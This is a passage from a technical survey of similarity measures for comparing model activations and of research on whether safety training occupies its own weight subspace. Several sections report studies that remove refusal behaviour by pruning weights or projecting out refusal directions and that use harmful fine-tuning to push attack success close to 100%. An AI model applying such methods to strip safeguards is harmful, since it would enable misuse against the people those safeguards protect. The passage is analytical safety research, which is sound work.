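With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. The figure is lower for real activations, which usually have most of their variance in relatively few directions, but the debiased version of CKA that the same paper recommends is still safer. It averages about 0 for unrelated data and can be negative.

### Distances, rotations and neighbours

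Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures how dissimilar each pair of inputs is in each model, then correlates the two sets of dissimilarities, often with a Spearman correlation. RSA's invariances depend on the dissimilarity measure. Rotating the activation vectors does not change the Euclidean distances between them, but it can change "one minus the correlation", because a correlation subtracts each vector's mean over its neurons.

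The example has six pairs of prompts. Using Euclidean distances, RSA gives 0.5 for model A. The reversed harm signal changes the squared distances only from 36 to 40 or from 40 to 36, but this changes the ranks of four pairs, and ranks do not reflect how small the changes were.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how far apart the activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection *Q*:

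$$\mathcal P(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\sum_is_i}$$

The $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Unlike CKA, the distance changes if one model's activations are uniformly larger, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same overall size.

At least two formulas turn this distance into a similarity. One is the cosine after the best rotation, $\sum_is_i/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$, which is 0.9 for model A. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses another, $1-\mathcal P/\|Y\|_F$, which is 0.55 for the same data. The cosine is easier to compare with CKA because it sums the singular values, while CKA sums their squares. In the case with 100 replaced components, CKA is 0.99 and this cosine is 0.5.

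CKNNA is a variant of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, defines a mask $\alpha(i,j)$ that equals 1 if inputs *i* and *j* are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centred matrices of inner products,

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

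If the mask includes every pair, this is ordinary CKA. As printed, the formula uses the same mask throughout, so it drops any pair of inputs that are neighbours in only one of the models. If a single pair remained, the score would be 1 or −1 regardless of the rest of the data. An implementation that recomputes the mask for each of the three sums would keep the dropped pairs in the denominator and give a lower score, so the code is worth checking before comparing published values.

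Shenfeld and colleagues used CKNNA to compare a language model with fine-tuned versions of itself on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning task. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers, had a CKNNA of 0.94 with the original model. The version trained on example answers had a CKNNA of 0.56, although both versions reached similar accuracy on the new task.

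Comparing only nearest neighbours does not always make a score more sensitive to minor directions. For example, with *k* = 1, CKNNA between the base model and model A is 1, because each prompt's nearest neighbour is still the other prompt in the same language.

### The space of inputs and the space of neurons

CKA depends on the patterns $u_i$, which have one entry per input. Researchers can also take the top directions $v_i$ over the neurons in each model and compute the principal angles between the subspaces they span. The two comparisons can give opposite results:

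| Score | Unaffected by | Base and A | Base and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared) | any invertible linear map | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.99 | 1 |
| RSA (Euclidean, ranked) | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.5 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9 | 1 |
| CKNNA (*k* = 1) | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 1 |
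| MSO of top neuron direction | reassigning activations among inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Mean cosine, prompt by prompt | uniform scaling | 0.9 | 0 |

"Rotation" here includes reflections and reorderings of the neurons.

Model A produces the same four activation vectors as the base model but assigns two of them to different prompts. The directions over the neurons and the variance along each are therefore the same, and no comparison based on them can detect the change. In model B, the top direction has moved from the first neuron to the second, an angle of 90°, but the relationships between prompts are unchanged.

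### Why fine-tuned models are a special case

Invariance to rotation makes sense for unrelated networks because each network's next layer is trained on that network's own activations. Replacing the activations *X* with *XR*, for some rotation *R*, and the next layer's weights *W* with $R^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged, since $(XR)(R^{-1}W)=XW$.

A fine-tuned model starts with the same coordinates as its base, and its next layer may have changed very little. If the activations rotate and the next layer does not compensate, the output becomes *XRW*. If the next layer triggers a refusal whenever the second neuron is positive, the base model refuses the two harmful prompts. Model B, with the same next layer, refuses both English prompts and answers both French ones, whether or not they are harmful. All six scores in the upper part of the table are 1 despite this difference.

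*Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025) treats every rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the pretrained features as equivalent to the original. That seems reasonable if the layers that take the features as input are retrained too, but not if they are frozen.

A low cosine between matching activation vectors does not prove damage, because fine-tuning may have adjusted the next layer to compensate. It therefore helps to also report a score that ignores rotation, such as CKA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both cosine and CKA for models trained on clean and noisy data, because a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1 no matter how far the cosine fell. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) uses both scores to check whether two vision models share coordinates before copying a weight update from one to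 the other.

Procrustes can also separate the two kinds of change. The raw squared distance $\|X-Y\|_F^2$ is 8 for model A and 80 for model B. After the best rotation, it is still 8 for model A but 0 for model B. The difference between the raw and rotated distances is the part of the change that a new next layer could undo with a rotation.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures how closely the predictions of two linear readouts agree. One readout is fitted to predict a label for each input from *X*, and the other to predict the same labels from *Y*, both with a penalty on large weights. CKA is their average agreement over random labels, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. CCA is the same average with a penalty on large outputs instead.

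This comparison differs from a measure of capability loss in two ways. It uses newly fitted readouts, whereas a model's performance depends on the layers it already has. It also averages over random labels, whereas a capability depends on particular ones. For the label "harmful", the base model and model A have an agreement of exactly 0, even though the normalised average is 0.99. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for a chosen label may be useful when there is a specific hypothesis to test, and refusal of harmful requests seems like a natural case.

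### What is proved about how the scores relate

Several results connect the scores mathematically, but the guarantees are weak for wide layers.

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) proves that the Procrustes distance can be computed from $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ without finding a rotation. The distance is zero exactly when all the Euclidean distances between inputs are the same in both models. The paper also bounds the Procrustes cosine in terms of CKA, but the bounds depend on the ranks of the two matrices. If both have rank 1,000 and CKA is 0.9, the lower bound on the cosine is 0.03. On simulated matrices, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three.

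A high enough CKA does imply a good Procrustes match, as Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove. Take the best rotation of *X* onto *Y* after one overall rescaling of *X*. If *c* is the CKA, their bound on the remaining squared error, as a fraction of the total variance of *Y*, works out at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-c)}{R}}$$

Here *r* is the rank of the difference between $YY^\top$ and the rescaled $XX^\top$. *R* is the participation ratio of *Y*, $(\sum_j\mu_j)^2/\sum_j\mu_j^2$, which measures how many directions the variance effectively occupies. For the base model and model A, the bound and the actual error are both 20%.

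For a realistic layer, the bound is much less useful. With 1,001 inputs, *r* could be as high as 1,000. If *R* is 10 and CKA is 0.99, the bound is 141% of the variance, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, CKA would need to be at least 0.99995. The proof gives a better rate when the ranks are fixed and no nonzero component is very small, but activations often have many small components. Because the result allows any rotation, even a CKA of exactly 1 would not rule out the failure in model B.

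Harvey and colleagues (2024) prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations guarantees that newly fitted readouts will give similar predictions on average. Similar predictions on average guarantee a small distance only if the difference between the two models is concentrated in a few directions, because many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average readout.

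Neighbour-based scores can disagree with CKA in both directions, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). If fine-tuning stretches the distances between inputs without changing their order, every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall. Random noise in the distances lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the noise's variance divided by the square of the distances' overall spread. Noise that is small compared with that spread will barely affect CKA but could still reshuffle inputs that are close together.

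Low CKA doesn't imply a loss of function either. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same output from the same two features. The first has *M* copies of one feature and one copy of the other, and the second has the reverse. An invertible linear map converts one set of activations into the other exactly, but their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which is about 0.2 for ten copies and tends to 0 as *M* grows.

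## Do activation similarity scores track real differences between models?

Activation similarity scores track large differences fairly well, such as those between early and late layers. They are much less reliable for models that differ only in their random seed, which is closer to the problem of spotting damage in a fine-tuned model. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers already knew how the models differed.

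### Reacting to changes that matter

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a similarity score should change when a network's behaviour changes (sensitivity) and stay about the same when it does not (specificity). They mainly tested this on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model than today's large language models.

To test specificity, they compared BERT models trained on the same data from different random starts, expecting the same layer in two models to be similar. By PWCCA, one model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer closer to the other model's seventh layer than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model.

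To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detectable once a score put the damaged layer further from the original than the same layer of a model with a different random seed. CKA detected the damage only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes detected it with about 85% deleted (accuracy 70%), and PWCCA with about 55% deleted (accuracy 75%).

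That threshold is stricter than necessary for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model is usually much more similar to its base model than to one trained from a different random initialization, so smaller changes could be detectable.

Ding and colleagues then took the most accurate model or layer in each set as a reference, and correlated the distance of the others from it with the gap in accuracy. These are the Spearman correlations for language:

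| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

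The third row is the most relevant to fine-tuning. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores computed only from activations on ordinary data predicted part of this variation, so they might help foresee problems on unseen prompts. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the rankings, and the scores in the last two rows had little or no predictive power.

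### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests use sets of ten models that differ only in their training seed, which gives 45 pairs per set. One correlates the similarity of each pair's activations with the difference in the two models' accuracy. The other correlates it with how much their individual predictions differ, since two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

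Three more tests compare groups of models trained in deliberately different ways:

- with different shares of random labels;
- with an artificial "shortcut" in the inputs that gives away the right answer more or less reliably;
- with different amounts of alteration to the training data.

A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

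No measure did well on every test. Linear CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, but it did badly even on some language tests. For BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, its scores had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in predictions. On the shortcut test, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier but 0.38 for BERT, and none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 for BERT. The shortcut test is relevant to value training because two models may give the same answers for different reasons.

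Rescaling the activations also made a large difference. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale both sets of activations to the same overall size. When used to separate BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, the unscaled version scored 0.86 and the scaled version 0.49. CKA also ignores overall size, so it may be worth reporting the size of the activations separately.

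Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on some of these results by combining several layers. They convert each layer's matrix of inner products between inputs into the transition probabilities of a random walk over the inputs. They then multiply the matrices for several layers and apply CKA to the products, which they call AD-CKA. AD-DistCorr does the same with distance correlation, a relative of CKA that starts from distances between inputs. On film reviews, the correlations were:

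| Measure | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Procrustes (scaled) | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Procrustes (unscaled) | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Jaccard (shared nearest neighbours) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
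| AD-DistCorr | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

Plain CKA did reasonably well on SmolLM2, which is closer than BERT to current chat models because it has 1.7 billion weights and generates text. Small differences between the correlations in the table mean little, because each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.15 even if the 45 pairs were independent. The pairs are not independent, since each model appears in nine of them.

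The best layers for the combined measures also depended on the test. Layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers for predictions. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which layers work best might choose others and get weaker results.

Khandait and Gerken also tried the two hardest tests from Ding and colleagues. AD-CKA raised the best Spearman correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (Their table appears to have the Spearman and Kendall headings swapped, judging by the older figures it repeats.)

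### Too few inputs

Some of CKA's failures have known causes. For example, unrelated layers can score high by chance when they have more neurons than there are inputs. The diagonal of $XX^\top$ contains each input's inner product with itself, which is always positive. In a wide layer of random features, these diagonal entries are large and nearly equal, while the other entries are small by comparison. Two such matrices resemble each other because each is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

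Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows, where one matrix had 1,024 columns and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Their approximation gives a CKA of 0.07 with 10 columns and 0.71 with 250,000, even though the matrices are unrelated. They also compared image networks with human brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely changed ordinary CKA but reduced debiased CKA to zero.

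Debiasing replaces the sums in the formula with unbiased estimates. For linear CKA, a simpler correction sets the diagonals to zero before computing the cosine.

In a before-and-after comparison, the bias makes the change look smaller than it is, especially when there are few prompts. Suppose a researcher compares a base model with its fine-tuned version on 200 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, using a layer with 4,096 neurons. Random activations would score 0.95 on the first set and 0.29 on the second. CKA could therefore be lower on the harmless prompts just because there are more of them, which would look like damage to capabilities. The gap would be smaller for real activations, but it is still best to use equal numbers of prompts as well as debiasing.

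Debiasing does not remove sampling noise. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby inputs was still slightly less stable with 30,000.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a correction for chance similarity that works with any score. The method shuffles one model's inputs and recomputes the score 200 times to find a threshold that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. It then rescales the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the researcher reports only the best-matching pair of layers, the method must repeat that search for each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

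The correction changed the paper's conclusions about whether vision and language models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Shuffling is a weak test for fine-tuning, though, because it shows only whether two models are related at all, and a fine-tuned model is nearly always related to its base.

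### A few inputs that dominate

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when some inputs' activations all move the same distance in the same direction. Let *f* be the fraction of inputs that stay put, up to one half, and let $\bar x_S$ be their average activation after centring. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered activations tends to

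$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}$$

where *R* is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in the original activations. Moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so the formula also covers a single outlier, with *f* equal to one over the number of inputs. With 1,000 prompts and *R* = 10, moving one typical prompt far enough lowers CKA to 0.003, even though the other 999 have not changed.

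Moving one prompt's activation a finite distance in only one model can sharply lower CKA. If the activation moves in a new direction by 10 times the typical activation length, CKA is still 0.95, but at 30 times it is 0.33. CKA can also be misleadingly high. If both models place the same prompt's activation 30 typical lengths away, CKA is about 0.89 even when their activations on all the other prompts are unrelated. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs of this kind.

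Value training could plausibly shift the activations for a whole group of prompts, such as all the harmful ones, in one direction. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, the difference between the two halves initially accounts for 1% of the variance, and *R* is again 10. As the shift grows, CKA approaches 0.03. Yet the activations for the harmless prompts don't change, and if the shift is parallel to the boundary between the groups, the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margins.

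The same push leaves CKA at exactly 1 on the harmful prompts alone, because centring removes any shift that all the inputs share. Researchers should therefore compute CKA separately for each kind of prompt and report it along with the shift in each group's average activation. Recomputing the score without the few activations with the largest norms would show whether they dominate it. Debiasing does not solve either problem.

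### Variation that the task does not use

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train small networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity between their activations. They point out that, under a penalty on CKA, the new network could keep the old solution in one subspace and lower the score by adding strong, irrelevant activity in other directions. If the old solution uses *k* directions and there are *P* inputs, this can reduce CKA to about $\sqrt{k/P}$, or 0.1 for 10 directions and 1,000 inputs.

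That limit requires overwhelming noise in a very large number of directions. More moderate noise lowers CKA mostly when it is concentrated in a few directions. For example, suppose the variance across 1,000 inputs is spread equally over ten directions, and irrelevant activity with the same total variance is added. CKA falls to about 0.30 if the added activity is all in one direction, 0.71 if it is spread over ten, and only 0.99 if it is spread over 4,000.

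A single strong new feature, perhaps one that tracks the format of the answer, could therefore make a harmless fine-tuning run look destructive. Debiasing does not help, since strong enough noise drives debiased CKA towards zero too. Qian and Pehlevan seem to be mistaken in saying that RSA falls even faster, in proportion to 1/*P*. Their final formula divides the mean of a set of squared distances by the root mean square of those same squared distances, and this ratio does not shrink as inputs are added.

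They avoid the loophole by fitting a linear map from the new network's activations to the reference network's. In their example, this fit remains perfect despite the added activity, whereas a fit in the opposite direction explains only *k*/*P* of the variance. In a before-and-after comparison, the useful direction is from the fine-tuned model to the base model. Researchers should measure the fit on held-out prompts. Otherwise, as with CCA, it will normally be perfect when there are more neurons than prompts. A good fit shows that the old information is still present, but the later layers may no longer use it.

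### Layers that look alike regardless

CKA can also be high in layers where the relevant change hardly appears. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They trained an image classifier on ten classes and compared it with models retrained from scratch without one of those classes. In the first three of the four layers they examined, CKA between the original and a retrained model was around 0.9, although the original had unlearned nothing and still recognised the omitted class 98.65% of the time. The CKA figure is rough because it comes from only one retrained model.

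In the last layer before the output, the original model differed clearly from the retrained models only on images of the missing class. On those images, its average CKA with the retrained models was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for another retrained model. On the other nine classes, it was 0.916, within the range of 0.914 to 0.936 between retrained models. If the first three layers showed no gap, averaging over all four would shrink the gap on the missing class from 0.22 to about 0.06.

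Similarity scores for early layers may be especially uninformative in large models. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained image networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider, and that this happens at smaller widths for early layers.

Even in the last layer, CKA gave a questionable ranking. On the missing class, a model treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB had a CKA similarity of 0.52 to a retrained model, lower than the untouched original's. But a linear classifier trained on the activations identified the class with 98.2% accuracy in the original, 46.0% in the SCRUB model and 45.1% in a retrained model. Yong and colleagues treat the low CKA as evidence that SCRUB does not reproduce retraining, which is reasonable if the aim is to match the geometry. However, CKA ranks the original and the SCRUB model in the wrong order for how much information about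 the class remains readable.

Their study does offer a better baseline than a fixed cut-off such as 0.9. They retrained ten models with different seeds, measured CKA between every pair, and checked whether an unlearned model fell outside that range. A further retrained model, held out as a check, fell outside it in about 0.1% of bootstrap resamples, while the SCRUB model fell outside it in all of them. For a fine-tuned language model, a comparable baseline would be the range of layer-by-layer CKA scores between the base model and several copies fine-tuned on harmless data with different seeds.

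## Do safety updates occupy a subspace of their own?

If safety had a subspace of its own, interference would be easy to predict, because later training could damage refusals only by entering that subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues count a subspace as a safety subspace only if updates that affect safety, for better or worse, lie mostly inside it and updates from unrelated training barely overlap with it. Several papers report something close to this, but Ponkshe and colleagues find no evidence for it. All of these studies measure safety by how models respond to harmful requests.

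### The case for a separate subspace

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for parts of Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusals and little else. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the error on a dataset would change if the weight were set to zero. They did this for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high only for refusals. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the model's total, raised attack success to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

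That result is looser than it sounds because guessing would score about 37.5%. Three of the six tests have two options per question, and the others mostly have four. A model that falls from 58% to 50% has lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Their second method gave a cleaner result. They took the SVD of each layer's outputs, again once for refusals and once for ordinary answers. If $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_u$ project onto the main output directions for refusals and for ordinary answers, they subtracted

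$$(I-\Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W$$

from the weights *W*. This is the part of the weights that writes to the main refusal directions, minus whatever lies along the main directions for ordinary answers. Using six refusal directions and 96 ordinary ones, they raised attack success on plain harmful requests to 71%, and accuracy stayed at 58%. (They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, including nonsense, but the unchanged accuracy suggests that the model still worked.)

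When Wei and colleagues deleted just the top refusal direction without protecting the ordinary directions, accuracy fell to 38%, about the level of guessing. The model therefore needed the main refusal direction for everything else too, and only the part that remained after they set the shared part aside was specific to safety.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, make a stronger claim, that safety has a low-rank subspace that is stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and computed the weight update. They then projected this update onto the main output directions of each layer, measured on refusals, and added only the projected part to the original model:

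| Model | Refusals (AdvBench) | Hard reasoning | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| With the whole safety update | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 | 81.0 |
| With the projected update | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 |

The projection kept the gain in refusals and removed the damage to capabilities. This would be strong evidence of isolation if a random subspace of the same size, or one built from ordinary answers, had failed to do the same, but Zhou and colleagues report neither control. They compared their method only with DARE, which deletes random entries of an update and rescales the rest. In this experiment, DARE scored identically to the whole update on six of the seven tests, so the comparison adds little.

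Their theoretical argument doesn't fill the gap. They reason that the part of the update that harms capabilities has no effect on safety, so it cannot be among the main directions of the outputs on refusals. But an SVD ranks directions by how much of the output lies along them, regardless of whether they affect safety. Refusals are also ordinary English sentences, and the 38% result from Wei and colleagues shows that a top refusal direction can be essential for general ability. The subspace may not be very small, either. At one of Zhou and colleagues' settings, the share of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30%.

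*Safety at One Shot* (2026) also reports that safety gradients are low-rank, and that a single refusal example gives nearly the same subspace as a whole batch. This is useful for estimating a safety subspace with little compute. However, refusals are fairly similar, so their gradients could agree with one another and still overlap with the gradients for mathematics.

### Is it dangerous to leave the alignment direction?

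Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, worked with a single direction, the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. They moved three chat models along this alignment direction, and along the direction of an update from harmful fine-tuning, to see how far each could go before it became unsafe:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
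|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The measurements support the claim that safety fails quickly along the particular direction in which harmful training moves the weights, which is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues concluded more broadly that leaving the alignment direction is what damages safety. But nearly all random directions are also close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Yang and colleagues start from an earlier finding that models stay safe under moderate random changes to their weights.

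They also argue that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random updates are, with average cosines of 0.00063 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. The random figure looks too high. Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.00024 for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and smaller still for a whole model. A cosine of 0.0085 would correspond to only about 14,000 dimensions. Compared with the 0.00024 expected for one matrix, the harmful updates are slightly less perpendicular than random ones.

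To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues penalised the part of each fine-tuning update perpendicular to the alignment direction. On a news classification task with some harmful examples mixed in, this cut unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. Penalising the part along the alignment direction did not help. But at a cosine of 0.00063, the part along a single alignment direction would be less than a millionth of the update's squared length. If the fine-tuning updates had a similar cosine, the first penalty restrained almost the whole update and the second restrained almost none of it. A penalty on the overall size of the update would have been a better control.

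The near-zero cosines do show that harmful fine-tuning stops the model from refusing without moving it back toward the base model.

### Comparing updates with one another

Ponkshe and colleagues included the random controls that Zhou and colleagues lacked. They fine-tuned five chat models from the Llama and Qwen families separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They then projected each resulting update onto the top *k* left singular vectors of the alignment update, which is again the chat model's weights minus the base model's. Because these are left singular vectors, the comparison concerns output directions. For one control they picked *k* singular vectors of the alignment update at random, and for the other they took *k* directions from a random matrix.

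If the top alignment directions were specific to safety, the projection would preserve the effect of harmful training and block the effect of mathematics training. The table gives results for the top half of the directions and for a subspace of the same size from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths (%): chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harm: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update |
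|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 | 53 | 55 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 | 22 | 25 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 | 64 | 65 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 | 75 | 76 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 | 25 | 26 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

The top alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did, but they contained no more of either update's energy. The energy contained grew in proportion to *k* for all three kinds of subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether the training is useful or harmful.

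Ponkshe and colleagues also describe the two effects as equal, but their numbers don't quite support this. The advantage of the top half over the random half was 9% to 14% of the full update's effect on mathematics, and 13% to 33% of its effect on harmfulness. The harmfulness figure was clearly larger in four of the five models, so some directions could matter more for safety than for mathematics. But their table shows no advantage for harmfulness in either Llama model when they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers.

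The mixed training was meant to test whether removing the alignment directions from an update works as a defence. If harm had its own subspace, removing them from the mixed update should reduce harmfulness more than mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues report that both fell together. They base this on plots, but the accompanying table seems to come from a different experiment. Its caption refers to projection onto the alignment directions, not removal of them. Its scores also rise towards those of the full update as *k* grows, whereas removing more directions should move them back towards the chat model's.

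Neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the results on the two smaller Qwen models. Across the projections, their scores on a broad knowledge exam stayed at about 61–62% and 64–65%, and they refused less than about 6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time in the 1.5B model also did not separate safety from mathematics.

### Why overlap between useful and harmful updates matters

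Ponkshe and colleagues then used MSO, the average squared cosine of the principal angles, to compare the mathematics, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped the most, and the harmful and alignment updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model.

If safety updates had their own subspace, we would expect the opposite. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so both would have to move the weights within that subspace. They would move them in opposite directions, but MSO ignores sign, so this would not reduce the measured overlap. We would expect mathematics training to move the weights little within the subspace, so the harmful update should overlap more with the alignment update than with the mathematics update.

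The comparison is not entirely fair, though. The mathematics and harmful updates start from the same chat model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from the developer's much more extensive training. Altaf's experiments showed that updates from short fine-tuning runs on unrelated data can overlap about five times as much as random subspaces do. Directions common to fine-tuning in general could therefore explain why the mathematics and harmful updates are so close.

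It is fairer to hold the alignment update constant and compare how much the harmful and mathematics updates each overlap with it. In some cases, the harmful and alignment updates were the least similar of the three pairs, so the alignment update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one. The gap was larger when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the alignment update with one from their own safety tuning, which overlapped much more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

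This is probably Ponkshe and colleagues' best evidence against a safety subspace, but it has two weaknesses. The mathematics run lasted about 625 steps and the harmful run only 125, so the harmful update may have been noisier, which would lower its overlap with everything. The safety tuning also reduced the harmfulness score of Llama-2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's chat version scores 1.74, so the safety update is a poor guide to where safety is stored. They did get similar results on Llama-3.2 1B after safety tuning with DPO, a form of preference training.

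MSO could also miss a small safety subspace. If two updates each have 500 main directions and share exactly ten, those ten add only 0.02 to the MSO. The subspace that Wei and colleagues removed had at most six dimensions per matrix, so it could easily exist without making the harmful and alignment updates the closest pair.

The same problem affects another test, which Ponkshe and colleagues ran on activations. They compared the main activation directions for mathematics prompts with those for two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the harmful sets were not consistently closer to each other than to the mathematics prompts. But two groups of prompts can span the same subspace and still differ clearly along one direction within it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing such a direction can control refusals in a given model, and argue only that this does not establish a stable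 subspace used for safety alone.

### Comparing safety updates with the original weights

Mou and colleagues asked how a safety update relates to the weights the model already had. They trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Knowledge exam | Competition maths |
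|---|---|---|---|
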